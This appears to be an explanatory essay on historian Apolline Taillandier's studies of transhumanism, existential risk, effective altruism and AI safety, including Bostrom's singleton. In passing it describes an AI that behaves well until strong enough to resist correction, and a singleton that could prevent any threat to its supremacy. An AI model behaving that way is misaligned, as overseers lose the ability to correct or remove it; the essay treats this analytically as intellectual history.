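# Apolline Taillandier on the intellectual history of AI safety and effective altruism

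## Who is Apolline Taillandier, and how does she study ideas about AI?

Apolline Taillandier is a political theorist and historian of ideas at the University of Cambridge. She mainly studies transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome the basic limits of their bodies and minds. She treats it as political thought, examining what its supporters say about freedom, markets and government as well as their predictions about machines and medicine. She also studies the people who warn that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and the philanthropists who fund work on that danger, since some leading figures in those groups are transhumanists or have worked closely with them.

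### Career and present post

Taillandier studied in Paris at Sciences Po, a social sciences university, where she received a first degree in 2012 and a master's in political theory in 2015. Her master's thesis already dealt with transhumanists and present-day justifications for eugenics. Jenny Andersson supervised it with Frédéric Gros, and later supervised her doctorate at the Max Planck Sciences Po Center, a research centre on instability in market societies. During her doctorate, according to her September 2024 CV, Taillandier also spent time in the sociology department at Berkeley (2018) and the politics department at Cambridge (2019). She received the doctorate in June 2021 for her thesis, "In the Name of Posthumanity". Her examiners included Duncan Bell, a Cambridge political theorist with whom she later wrote an article on transhumanist ideas of world order.

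From 2021 she held a joint research post at Cambridge and Bonn. At Cambridge she was based in the politics department and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI and its consequences, and at Bonn in the university's Center for Science and Thought. Her 2024 CV dates the joint post 2021–2024, but it also lists a four-year fellowship from a German foundation that began in 2021 and so would have run into 2025. She was most likely still a research fellow at Cambridge in mid-2026. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Apolline Taillandier* page listed her as a research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre in June 2026, and the University of Cambridge's *Dr Apolline Taillandier* page listed her in July as an academic adviser on its master's course in AI ethics and society. However, neither page is dated, and universities are slow to update staff pages. The Bonn post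 is less certain. The University of Bonn's *Dr. Apolline Taillandier* page listed her as a postdoctoral researcher as late as April 2026, but her most recent article, from 2025, gives only Cambridge addresses.

### The ideas she studies

Transhumanism, the posthuman and superintelligence are related ideas that are easy to confuse. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* describes transhumanism as "a body of thought centred on the pursuit of radical human improvement" through science and technology. That improvement might give one person a longer life or a better memory, or it might take the whole species beyond Earth. Transhumanists often write about the posthuman, a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities greatly exceed those of present humans. A posthuman could therefore be a much-altered person or a machine. Superintelligence is the narrower idea of an intellect that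 greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.

An existential risk is a risk that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The definition includes potential, so it covers more than extinction. For example, a permanent global tyranny would qualify even if it killed nobody. Anyone who uses the concept also needs some idea of what humanity might become, and transhumanists imagine much greater possibilities than most people do.

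AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) use the term to cover mathematical models of hypothetical superhuman systems, machine learning techniques and government plans for the most capable models. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act as people intend or value. Training a chatbot to follow its user's wishes is alignment work, but a law that obliges companies to report dangerous accidents belongs to AI safety more broadly.

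Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It is a little over fifteen years old, and its members compare charities, plan careers around their expected benefit to others and debate which problems should come first. Some of them are longtermists, who think decisions made now should give heavy weight to the welfare of people in the far future. Longtermist views vary in strength. In one passage, Taillandier and colleagues explain longtermism as giving future welfare significantly more weight than it gets at present; in another, they cite a version on which humanity's long-term future "matters more than anything else". Someone who accepts the milder view might move part of a charity budget from present needs to future ones, while someone who takes the stronger view literally could move all of it.

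The groups behind these ideas share people and money. Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher, led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until 2024. Open Philanthropy, a foundation committed to EA principles, has funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which began in 2000 as a transhumanist organisation. But someone can accept one of the ideas without accepting the others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presents AI safety as a matter of basic engineering, and a person could agree with him without being interested in posthumans or having a settled opinion about the far future. This distinction matters for Taillandier's work because she studies the historical connections between the ideas, and a historian couldn't discover a connection between AI safety and transhumanism if they were the same by definition.

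### Reading texts in the debates of their time

Taillandier describes her approach as "contextualist" in *In the name of posthumanity* (2021). Historians such as Quentin Skinner and J. G. A. Pocock developed contextualism from the 1960s to study political thought. They treat a text as a contribution to an argument that was under way when the author wrote it, and ask whom the author was answering and what political vocabulary was available.

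A contextualist studying the claim that people should be free to redesign their own bodies wants to know where it came from and what purpose it served, while a moral philosopher would ask whether it is right. One writer may defend the claim as a libertarian, arguing that people own their bodies and the state should not interfere. Another may defend it as a utilitarian, arguing that healthier and cleverer people would raise total welfare. Because the two agree about the technology, a historian who recorded only their forecasts would miss their political disagreement.

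In the thesis, Taillandier applies this method to American, British and transnational settings from the early 1960s onwards, and studies transhumanist writing alongside the histories of postwar Anglo-American liberalism and Cold War science and technology. Liberalism here means the broad tradition of political theory built around individual freedom, which extends far beyond the American left. Taillandier (2023) summarises the book she is making from the thesis, whose central argument is that after the Second World War transhumanism turned into "a set of attempts to safeguard the liberal future". In her account, transhumanists both borrowed from liberal thought and altered it, so that ideas about posthumans entered moral and political theory, policy analysis and even machine learning.

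That last step explains why she also uses science and technology studies (STS), which examines how scientific work and social life shape each other. Historians of political thought usually follow ideas through books and speeches. Taillandier also wants to follow them into technical practice, which she argues can change what political concepts mean. One tool for this is the "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from the STS scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim for a shared vision of future technology joined to a shared vision of a good society. A forecast of superintelligence can be read this way, because it is a prediction about computers that usually includes some view about who ought to control them.

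A weakness of this approach, or at least a choice readers should notice, is that the explanation depends heavily on the context, which the historian picks. Taillandier picked liberalism, and her summary uses the term for a range of views from libertarianism to utilitarianism. That range covers a great deal of English-language political argument since 1945, so it is not very surprising that she finds liberal themes in transhumanist texts. Her narrower claims are more informative, where she can show that a particular writer took a particular argument from a particular source and changed it. Another scholar might read the same texts alongside the history of religion or of science fiction and reach a different account, and both accounts could be true.

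### What the interviews can and cannot show

Between 2016 and 2021, Taillandier studied published and archival materials and carried out 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. For the 2025 article on effective altruism, she added 15 interviews on AI safety, for a total of 61. Her co-authors contributed their own research, Samantha Vanderslott on campaigns against neglected tropical diseases and Neil Stephens on meat grown from animal cells. The three developed the article's themes together over four years, so they share its conclusions, including those that draw on Taillandier's AI interviews.

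Sixty-one interviews is a substantial base for studying a small and fairly closed set of communities, but the article doesn't explain how Taillandier found her interviewees, as it does for Vanderslott, who started her original study with a chosen group and followed up further contacts from there. It is therefore hard to know whether critics inside the movement, or people who had left it, were as likely to be interviewed as enthusiasts. The article identifies interviewees by role and not by name. This is normal in sociology and probably made them franker, but readers can't check a remark against the speaker's public record or tell whether two remarks come from the same person. Interviews of this kind also can't establish how common an opinion is. Taillandier and colleagues use a 2019 community survey to describe the age, politics and education of effective altruists in general.

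The main round of interviews ended in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI safety was then a small specialism, and people who joined it often had to defend the decision to sceptical colleagues. Their explanations are good evidence for how the field formed, but much weaker evidence for why people enter it now, when governments and large companies employ staff to do the work.

Taillandier and colleagues report that one interviewee, a graduate student in computer science, at first rejected the case for AI safety because it did not seem to fit what he knew about the technology. He changed his mind because of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how to value the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. He came to think that the welfare of future people mattered more than he had supposed, and this moral argument led him to reconsider his career and enter the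 field. His testimony is valuable to a historian studying how philosophical ideas can redirect scientific work, though people do tidy up their motives when they look back, so letters or posts from the time would be a useful check.

The student's change of heart doesn't show whether his early technical doubts about AI were correct. Finding out whether advanced AI is dangerous requires looking at how AI systems behave, what they can do and how well people can control them, and no number of interviews about belief can supply that. Taillandier's history doesn't refute the worry about superintelligence either. Even if she is right that much of that worry has transhumanist roots, a warning from an eccentric source can still be accurate. Readers can use her history to identify the assumptions that came with the warning, then examine each one.

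### Feminist ideas in computing

Her other line of research is on feminism and the history of computing. In 2023 she published "AI in a Different Voice", a chapter on computers, learning and gender difference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s, in the Oxford University Press volume *Feminist AI*. The chapter is related to a wider project on feminist ethics in artificial intelligence since the 1960s. Much of that project is about Logo, a programming language for teaching children, and the people who worked on it at MIT and at Edinburgh's AI laboratory. She describes it as a study of how Logo went from being a libertarian tool to a feminist one, and of how feminist ethics, theories of knowledge and developmental psychology took on new forms in the process. She also studies how scientists and companies adopt and reinterpret norms of gender justice. Her method is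 much the same as in her work on superintelligence, in that she takes a technical project and asks which political and moral ideas went into it.

### Which of her planned works have appeared

Two articles that were unpublished at the time of Taillandier's 2024 CV are now in print. A journal had already accepted her article with Bell, and the one on effective altruism was under review. Three other works on the CV don't seem to be out as of December 2026. The first is a book drawn from her thesis, also called *In the Name of Posthumanity*. It was in preparation in 2024, and she is completing it, according to a University of Cambridge biography that was still online in July 2026. The second is "Transhumanism as Ideology", a chapter listed as forthcoming in the *Routledge Handbook of Ideology Analysis*. An earlier CV, from February 2023, listed it under a slightly different title in a volume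 due in 2025. The third is "Homesteading in Outer Spaces", an article on transhumanists and the critique of the state, which was under review in 2024. For now, her 2021 thesis is her only book-length treatment of transhumanism.

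## What kinds of future did transhumanists imagine?

In 2021, the year she finished her thesis, Taillandier also published two shorter pieces on how transhumanists picture the future. The more ambitious, *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, is a nineteen-page article in the journal *History and Theory*. She works mainly from American sources from the 1960s onwards and concentrates on cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. Supporters of all three expected humans to give way to something greater, but Taillandier argues that they had quite different ideas of how this would happen.

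In the article's abstract, Taillandier names three posthuman futures, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She also lists three "liberal" conceptions of historical agency, or ideas about who or what drives history. These are the unlimited liberty of individuals who remake themselves with technology, the market's ability to order knowledge, and the rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term. She doesn't say in the abstract which project, future and agent belong together, but if the lists are read in order, cryonics goes with the Promethean future and individual liberty, nanotechnology with the spontaneous future and the market, and superintelligence with the scalar future and the adding-up of interests. She probably intends these pairings, and they fit most of what people in each field wrote.

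### Cryonics and the self-made posthuman

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, started the movement with his book *The Prospect of Immortality*. The book came out in 1964, at the height of the Cold War, and made him famous, as Jill Lepore recounts in *The Iceman*. Enthusiasts froze the first person two years later, but the freezing went badly and they had to bury the body within months.

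Ettinger wanted more than a second life. A cryonics group's web page for his later book, *Man Into Superman*, lists "revival, repair, rejuvenation, and improvement" as what future technology is supposed to provide. The first three would bring back an ordinary human, cured and young, but improvement is the transhumanist item because it may put that person on the way to becoming posthuman.

In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans. Calling a future "Promethean" suggests that people use technology to take powers they lack by nature. Change comes from individuals who refuse to accept limits, even death, and its driving force is "the unlimited individual liberty of the technologized self".

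Cryonics is an awkward example of this. The customer freely makes one bold decision, to sign up, but then lies in liquid nitrogen, possibly for centuries, and depends on a whole society to maintain the tank, invent a cure and choose to apply it. A Promethean account of cryonics therefore deals much more with the right to choose than with how the hoped-for future would come about.

### Nanotechnology and the market

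Transhumanists were excited by nanotechnology, by which they meant building materials and machines molecule by molecule. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and he is the obvious thinker to associate with the spontaneous future. Bell and Taillandier count him among the libertarian futurists who considered the free market the most efficient way to coordinate a society. They cite a 1988 paper on markets and computation that he wrote with Mark Miller.

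The word "spontaneous" recalls the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that prices bring it together. In his example, when a source of tin fails, the price rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of that source use less tin without being ordered to.

The same reasoning can apply to posthumans. Suppose tiny machines could rebuild human tissue cheaply. Firms would offer competing treatments, customers would choose between them, and the worst designs would lose money. After enough purchases, a new kind of being might exist that no one had planned. In this picture the market drives the change, no single customer has much influence, and a government with a plan for the ideal posthuman would probably hinder the process.

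### Superintelligence and the long run

The title of Taillandier's article echoes "Staring Into The Singularity", an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligences greater than ours take over the course of events and human forecasts stop working. Yudkowsky got the idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalls reading Vinge's description of "a place where extrapolation breaks down". He thought Vinge was right and immediately decided how he would spend the rest of his life, and he published "Staring Into The Singularity" within months.

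Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay in the message *Sites*, saying it would drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". He considered it futile to discuss life after the singularity, and offered readers an interim meaning of life, which was to get there as fast as possible. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the technologies, resources and actions needed to reach the singularity, and proposed an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000.

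"Scalar" is the least clear of Taillandier's labels. In mathematics a scalar is a quantity with a size but no direction, and the word can also mean "to do with scale". Either sense would fit the idea of agency that seems to go with it, "the rational aggregation of individual interests over the long term". Someone who reasons this way adds up how well things go for everybody, including people not yet born, and picks the course with the highest total.

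For example, suppose one policy would certainly save a million people today. Another would reduce the chance of a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, and the disaster would prevent ten billion future people from ever living. The second policy is worth ten million lives on average, so a person who counts possible future lives equally with present ones would choose it. This argument depends mainly on large numbers and long periods.

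Nick Bostrom reasons in much this way. Bell and Taillandier describe his "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, as an agent that could add up all present and future human values. Yudkowsky's early writing fits this way of reasoning less well. When he stated his aims in 1996 and 1999, he wrote about speed and what a determined group could build, and he didn't present the singularity as the result of weighing everyone's interests. If the scalar future includes these texts, the category has to include impatience as well as calculation.

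### Continuity and radical change

Taillandier argues that transhumanists imagine the passage to posthumanity as both continuous with the past and a radical break from it. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) calls the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the twentieth century, which makes the singularity look like the next stage of a familiar trend. But he also predicts "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth".

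Transhumanists have also looked for intellectual ancestors. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) quotes the Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet, who thought medicine might lengthen human life without any fixed limit, and Benjamin Franklin, who wished he could embalm drowned people so that someone could revive them later. In *Cyborgs, Selfish Genes, Moral Machines*, a talk she gave during her doctorate, Taillandier treated this Enlightenment ancestry as something transhumanists claim for themselves. Her caution was justified, because the resemblance between Franklin's wish and cryonics doesn't show that cryonicists learned anything from him.

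Zoltán Boldizsár Simon and Marek Tamm, the historians who commissioned the article, were more interested in the break. They began a series called "Historical Futures" in *History and Theory* in January 2021, and Taillandier's article was one of its twelve contributions. They proposed the term "disconnective futures" for a relationship between past and future that, according to *Concluding the “Historical Futures” project in History and Theory*, "was inconceivable to modernity". In *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, Simon (2018) had already argued that calling posthumanity a new era is paradoxical, because it is a historical claim about an era that would do away with the human subject of modern history.

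Taillandier gives more weight to what stays the same. In her view, transhumanists tried to think about unprecedented change "within the terms of postwar liberal projects", at a time when liberalism's future was in crisis and people were remaking it. The posthuman may have no human body, but it still resembles the person of liberal theory, who makes free choices, trades in markets and has interests that can be added up.

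Yudkowsky's essay is hard to reconcile with this reading. If beings smarter than humans are utterly incomprehensible, nobody can know whether they would value freedom or have any use for money. Taillandier's argument works better for the path to the singularity than for what comes after it, because Yudkowsky planned that path in quite ordinary terms, with an organisation, an allocation of effort and, for a while, the idea of starting an AI industry.

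### Where the three futures conflict and overlap

The three futures appear to share a "cosmic" destiny, in which humanity or its successors fulfil themselves on a scale far beyond present life. But people who imagine the same destiny can still disagree seriously about politics, for example over a drug that makes people much cleverer but sometimes kills them. Someone who puts individual liberty first would say that adults may take it, because their brains are their own. A believer in markets would let companies sell it and wait for customers, insurers and competitors to find out whether it was worth the risk. Someone who adds up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, might ban the drug or pay people to take it, depending on its total effect.

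The people Taillandier studies don't fit neatly into these categories. Max More, who with Tom W. Bell developed the libertarian form of transhumanism called extropianism from 1988, advocated cryonics. He also drew on Hayek and wrote an essay called "Order Without Orderers", so he has a place in both the Promethean and the spontaneous futures. The Iranian-American futurist F. M. Esfandiary is harder to place. He hoped that cryonics and other techniques would make humans immortal, which sounds Promethean, but he called leaving decisions about reproduction to individuals "primitive". Even Yudkowsky's 1996 message announced a practical guide to improving one's own intelligence alongside the essay on the singularity.

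Most of these examples come from Taillandier's later article with Bell, so her own work supplies the evidence that the categories overlap. The categories are better for sorting arguments than people. More could combine individual liberty with faith in the market because, for a libertarian, a market is mostly a large number of individual choices. Adding up interests fits less well with either, since a big enough total can override anybody's choice. Bostrom, for instance, doubted that the market's "invisible hand" would preserve valuable activities that don't help anyone compete, such as leisure and play. Other scholars also see this split. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* treats transhumanism as a "schismatic" body of ideas and notes that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil contradict More's core principles.

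### How preventing catastrophe became a transhumanist aim

Taillandier's other piece from 2021, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, is a chapter in *Futures*, a volume edited by Jenny Andersson and Sandra Kemp. In the abstract, she distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman. She also names three ideas that run through them: revolutionary change, gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement technologies, and the reduction of existential risk to preserve intelligence and civilisation. Here too, the ideas probably correspond to the visions in the order listed.

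*Lectures et langages du transhumanisme* (Taillandier, 2019) describes how libertarian and liberal transhumanists both defended changes to human biology against critics who appealed to community or public deliberation. The libertarian Max More regarded all natural, moral and religious limits on self-transformation as illegitimate, so he welcomed a revolutionary break with the human condition. Liberals cared more about the conditions under which people choose, and could accept regulation or public subsidy as part of the ethical use of enhancement.

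The conservative vision in Taillandier's chapter seems to be about preserving intelligence and its long-term prospects, whatever body it ends up in. That would set it apart from the views of people who oppose human enhancement, who are often called "bioconservatives". Michael Sandel, for example, feared that genetic engineering would damage moral virtues such as temperance. Someone who mainly wants to preserve intelligence could accept the end of *Homo sapiens* if good successors took over, but see it as a disaster if there were no successors. Bell and Taillandier's later article supports this reading, since they find "conservative implications" in a paper on superintelligence by Bostrom and two colleagues.

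Transhumanist hope leads quite easily to fear of catastrophe, because anyone who expects an immense and wonderful future has a great deal to lose. The same belief that made Yudkowsky hurry in 1996 could therefore later give him a reason for caution. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the Singularity Institute's purpose as making an intelligence explosion less likely to end in disaster. In an intelligence explosion, machines clever enough to improve themselves do so repeatedly, leaving human abilities far behind. Yudkowsky had gone from urging people towards the singularity to warning that it might go badly.

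The possibility of catastrophe also weakened the case for a spontaneous future. In a market, a bad product loses money and a better one replaces it. Bostrom argued that a disaster that destroyed the species would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. A transhumanist who accepted this could still trust the market with ordinary inventions, but had a reason to want something else for the most dangerous ones. Yet pessimists did not simply replace optimists, because transhumanists were already discussing catastrophe in 1986, ten years before Yudkowsky urged everyone to hurry. Bostrom acknowledged Drexler's book from that year as a forerunner of his argument that preventing humanity's destruction can justify overriding national sovereignty.

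Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp who thanks Taillandier for comments on an earlier draft, gives a more suspicious account in a working paper on effective altruism. Gleiberman describes the turn from technological optimism to safety as part of a strategy for influencing policy and research, pursued by people who still wanted the same technologies built. But people can both want a technology and fear it, as many engineers do. To show that the turn was strategic, a historian would need evidence of what its leaders said to each other at the time, because their public statements would look much the same if they had simply changed their minds.

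## How does she connect transhumanist politics to existential risk from AI?

Taillandier makes this connection most fully in her 2024 article with Duncan Bell. Bell and Taillandier follow transhumanist politics from the 1920s to the present through three pairs of thinkers. They finish with Nick Bostrom and treat his proposals for dealing with dangerous AI as another transhumanist plan for reordering the world. Earlier transhumanists had already complained that a world of rival states was irrational. Bostrom added the more urgent complaint that rival states might fail to stop a technology that could kill everyone.

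### The first two pairs

J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal were British scientists and socialists who wrote after the First World War and looked to the Soviet Union as a model. Haldane, a geneticist, thought selective breeding might one day change people's character as quickly as reformers could change institutions, and he predicted that embryos would grow outside the womb. Bernal, a crystallographer, expected people to swap their organs for artificial parts and eventually to link their brains into a shared, nearly immortal mind. Both men hoped for a world government of experts and thought humanity would spread into space. Bernal imagined that Earth might become a "human zoo" for the people who stayed behind, so well managed that they wouldn't know anyone was observing them.

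The two Cold War thinkers, Julian Huxley and F. M. Esfandiary, had more modest plans for world government. Huxley, a British biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was the first head of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He had signed a 1938 appeal for a world federation under British leadership, but by the 1940s he thought a world without nations unlikely and put his hopes in education, science and the mass media. He was a liberal and an anti-communist who supported eugenics and didn't question the British colonial system. Esfandiary opposed colonialism and looked forward to the end of the nation and the family. He expected computer networks to let people govern themselves directly, making parliaments and ministries unnecessary. Yet he also wanted a UN-sponsored centre to select the cells from which future children would grow,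 which would give an institution a lot of power in a world without government.

Alexander Thomas, of the University of East London, objects to this reading of Esfandiary in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*. He says Bell and Taillandier present Esfandiary's position as post-ideological and anti-utopian, even though the belief that technology can remove every human limit is itself deeply ideological. Thomas is right about Esfandiary, but he mostly attacks a view that Bell and Taillandier don't hold. They write that Esfandiary's group, the UpWingers, "longed for a post-ideological future", which describes a wish. In the next sentence they refer to the group's "utopianism", and they never use the word "anti-utopian".

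### What changed and what stayed the same

Bell and Taillandier identify three shifts in transhumanism after the interwar years. The politics of leading transhumanists moved from socialism to liberalism in the broad sense. The movement's centre moved from Britain to the United States, as economic and scientific power did. Transhumanists also came to expect computing and AI, as well as biology, to transform humanity. These were changes of emphasis, with exceptions to each. Bostrom, for example, worked at Oxford and wrote about genetic enhancement as well as machines.

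They also find three features that socialist and liberal transhumanists share. The first is that transhumanists put remaking human nature ahead of designing better institutions, on the view that if people are aggressive and short-sighted by nature, changing them will help more than a new constitution would. The second is vanguardism, the belief that a scientific, technical or economic elite should lead humanity's future. The third is cosmopolitanism, which puts the claims of humanity, or posthumanity, above those of nations. Most transhumanists also want to expand (post)human dominion into outer space, and Bell and Taillandier coin the word "cosmos-politanism" for this extension. Huxley was an exception, because he thought travel to other planets was possible only in the remote future and that living on a round and limited Earth helped to unite people.

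The shared features fit some of the six men better than others. Bostrom writes at length about treaties and regulation, so it is hard to say he puts human nature before institutions, at least when he writes about risk. Max More wanted no one to rule, but he thought economic success reflected moral superiority, which is a kind of elitism. Bell and Taillandier chose their thinkers for influence and variety and don't claim to cover everyone, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary transhumanists.

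### Max More's world without states

More and the other extropians wanted to replace politics with markets and private agreements. Some accepted a minimal state to handle money and policing, but most wanted private firms to provide even national defence. More rejected libertarian parties too, and described his own position as "a politics of individual behaviour".

Max More expected states to keep control of Earth and looked to space as an alternative place for an extropian society. His co-founder, Tom W. Bell, proposed a settlement in international waters called Extropia, which people would join by consent and which would later form a loose alliance with similar communities. Under such a plan, each community could try its own rules, and people who disliked the results could leave.

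Bostrom was among the extropians who founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make room for other political views. His work on existential risk gives a strong reason to doubt More's plan. Letting many communities experiment is sensible if a failed experiment hurts only those who took part. But the right to leave a small settlement would protect nobody if that settlement could release a machine or a virus that killed everyone on Earth.

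### Bostrom's argument for global control

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* begins with the point that nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone in the way people have learned from epidemics and car crashes, so protection has to be ready before the first one happens. Engineers can learn a good deal from an AI system that misbehaves in a minor way, but the lesson might not carry over to a much more capable system, particularly one that behaved well only until it was strong enough to resist correction.

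Bostrom next argues that markets will provide too little protection, because reducing existential risk is a global public good. Suppose a programme to track asteroids cost a billion dollars a year and was worth one dollar a year to each of eight billion people. It would be worth eight times its cost, but a company couldn't easily sell it, because people who didn't pay would be just as safe as those who did. Future generations would also benefit, but they can't pay. Governments face a similar problem, as each can wait for another to act. This is a good argument for public funding and international cost-sharing, but it doesn't by itself show that a world authority is needed. Bostrom mentions that NASA, the American space agency, already tracks asteroids.

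Bostrom's argument about sovereignty goes much further. He asks readers to imagine that a leading laboratory has built a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Plans for tiny self-copying robots that could destroy the biosphere may already be on the internet, other laboratories will soon have similar machines, and there is no reliable defence. Most countries agree to restrict the technology, but a few refuse. Bostrom thinks the others should try persuasion first and, if that fails, threaten or use force. They should use no more force than they need, and might compensate the people of the country they attack. He says the need to save humankind here overrides the usual moral ban on violating another country's sovereignty.

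Bell and Taillandier quote that conclusion while discussing existential risks in general, including AI, and they leave out the words "in this case", which makes it sound broader than it was. They don't misrepresent Bostrom's overall position, since he says earlier in the same paper that respect for sovereignty "is not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. A more serious problem is that his example removes most of the uncertainty. Real governments would have to act on disputed forecasts, and a government that overestimated the danger could start an unnecessary war.

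AI had a fairly modest place in the 2002 paper. Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden ways intelligent life might end, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could advise on policy and help with other dangers. His later work continued to treat AI as both a source of risk and a way to reduce it.

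The clearest example is Bostrom's singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives it the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could take several forms, including a world state or an advanced AI system. Its main attraction is that it could solve coordination problems. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence. Both would be safer if both slowed down to test their systems, but neither does because each fears that the other would carry on. If they signed a treaty, they would still need to trust or inspect each other, but a singleton could enforce it.

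But a singleton could also make a mistake permanent, because if it can defeat every threat to its supremacy, nobody can remove it when it turns out to be cruel or wrong. The first one would have to be good enough from the start, the same difficulty Bostrom raised about existential risks. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Bell and Taillandier quote, he suggests that posthumans more competent than we are could design it to serve "all the parties that have a say in its construction", which offers little reassurance to people without a say. More's followers would add that people couldn't leave a singleton as they could a bad settlement at sea.

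### Are these ideas conservative?

Bell and Taillandier think Bostrom's approach to AI has "conservative implications". Their main evidence is *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter he wrote with two colleagues at Oxford (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2016, revised 2018, published 2020). It discusses which policy aims would become more important if superintelligence were on the way, and one of these is continuity. Bostrom and his colleagues worry that AI could make income and influence more unequal, until perhaps one person or country owned everything, and they call this "concentration". They also consider "permutation", in which people change places, so that being rich today is a weaker predictor of being rich tomorrow. "To the extent that one disvalues" such shifts, they write, one should want continuity.

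With that condition, Bostrom and his colleagues say that anyone who dislikes these shifts, either on moral grounds or because they expect to lose out, has a reason to want continuity. They don't say that the present distribution of wealth and power is fair, and a revolutionary who would welcome a great reshuffling could agree with the sentence and still not want any continuity. Bell and Taillandier quote the condition, but they introduce it by saying that drastic technological change was likely to leave economic elites and powerful states better off. In the 2018 version, Bostrom and colleagues explicitly decline to say that either kind of shift is likely, and claim only that extreme shifts are more likely with superintelligence than without it.

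Continuity is not always conservative. Preventing concentration could stop a company that invented superintelligence from taking over the economy, which would please most socialists. Preventing permutation, however, protects people who are already rich. Bostrom and his colleagues acknowledge in a note that the poor could expect to gain at the expense of elites if everyone swapped places at random. But they also want everyone to share in the benefits of superintelligence, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would bear some of the risk. They calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its present size, 5 per cent of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year.

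The chapter's method better supports Bell and Taillandier's case. Bostrom and his colleagues try to be "somewhat neutral" between common moral views, ideologies and the private interests of influential actors. A policy that has to appeal to people who are influential now probably won't threaten their position much, whatever its designers think of them. In that sense, it is reasonable to call the approach conservative.

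However, Bell and Taillandier also conclude that Bostrom's future would reproduce the organising principles of the present international order, and this is harder to accept. One of those principles is that no authority stands above states, and a singleton would end it. Bostrom and colleagues even consider favouring paths that would give one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. That would greatly concentrate power, so only some of their proposals would preserve the present order.

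### A constellation, a bundle or a Trojan horse?

Bell and Taillandier call transhumanism an "ideological constellation", a varied group of views whose supporters borrow from older political traditions and alter ideas such as freedom, equality and the state. The term covers both Bernal and More, who agreed about remaking the body despite differing on almost all economic questions.

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres proposed a tighter grouping, the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the effort to bring about the singularity), cosmism (a vision of intelligence spreading through the universe), rationalism (here an online movement for better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres link the bundle to eugenics and to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AI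 that can match people at most mental tasks. Bell and Taillandier cite Gebru and Torres's paper once, when discussing the funding of present-day transhumanism, and don't adopt the acronym.

Their history partly supports the idea of a bundle. Haldane, Huxley and Esfandiary all favoured some form of eugenics, Bostrom helped to found an organisation with other extropians, and longtermist philosophers have drawn on his work. But it also supports a common objection to the acronym, that one label hides serious disagreements, including over whether to regulate AI. Some libertarian transhumanists attacked the idea of a singleton as "AI vanguardism". In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas describes a newer movement, effective accelerationism, whose supporters want artificial general intelligence without regulation and dismiss longtermists as "doomers".

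Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, sees less variety and more planning, and calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Some of Gleiberman's best evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to emphasise safety and fairness to win public support. This shows that at least one leading transhumanist saw talk of safety as good tactics. It can't explain where Bostrom's concern came from, because he had presented an earlier version of *Existential Risks* in April 2001. He was speaking to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, so he wasn't just trying to reassure the movement's critics. Still, members of the association he co-founded had wanted academic respectability since the late 1990s, and a sober subject like extinction may have helped them get it.

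### Does it matter where the idea came from?

Bell and Taillandier say their history helps to clarify the political ideas behind debates about existential risk. They criticise the "political naivete" of much transhumanist speculation, but they never argue that AI is safe because transhumanists warned about it. They therefore avoid the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of its origin.

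It isn't obvious that Bostrom's idea of existential risk is typically transhumanist. A commentary published by the IEET, a think tank he co-founded in 2004, calls it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity.

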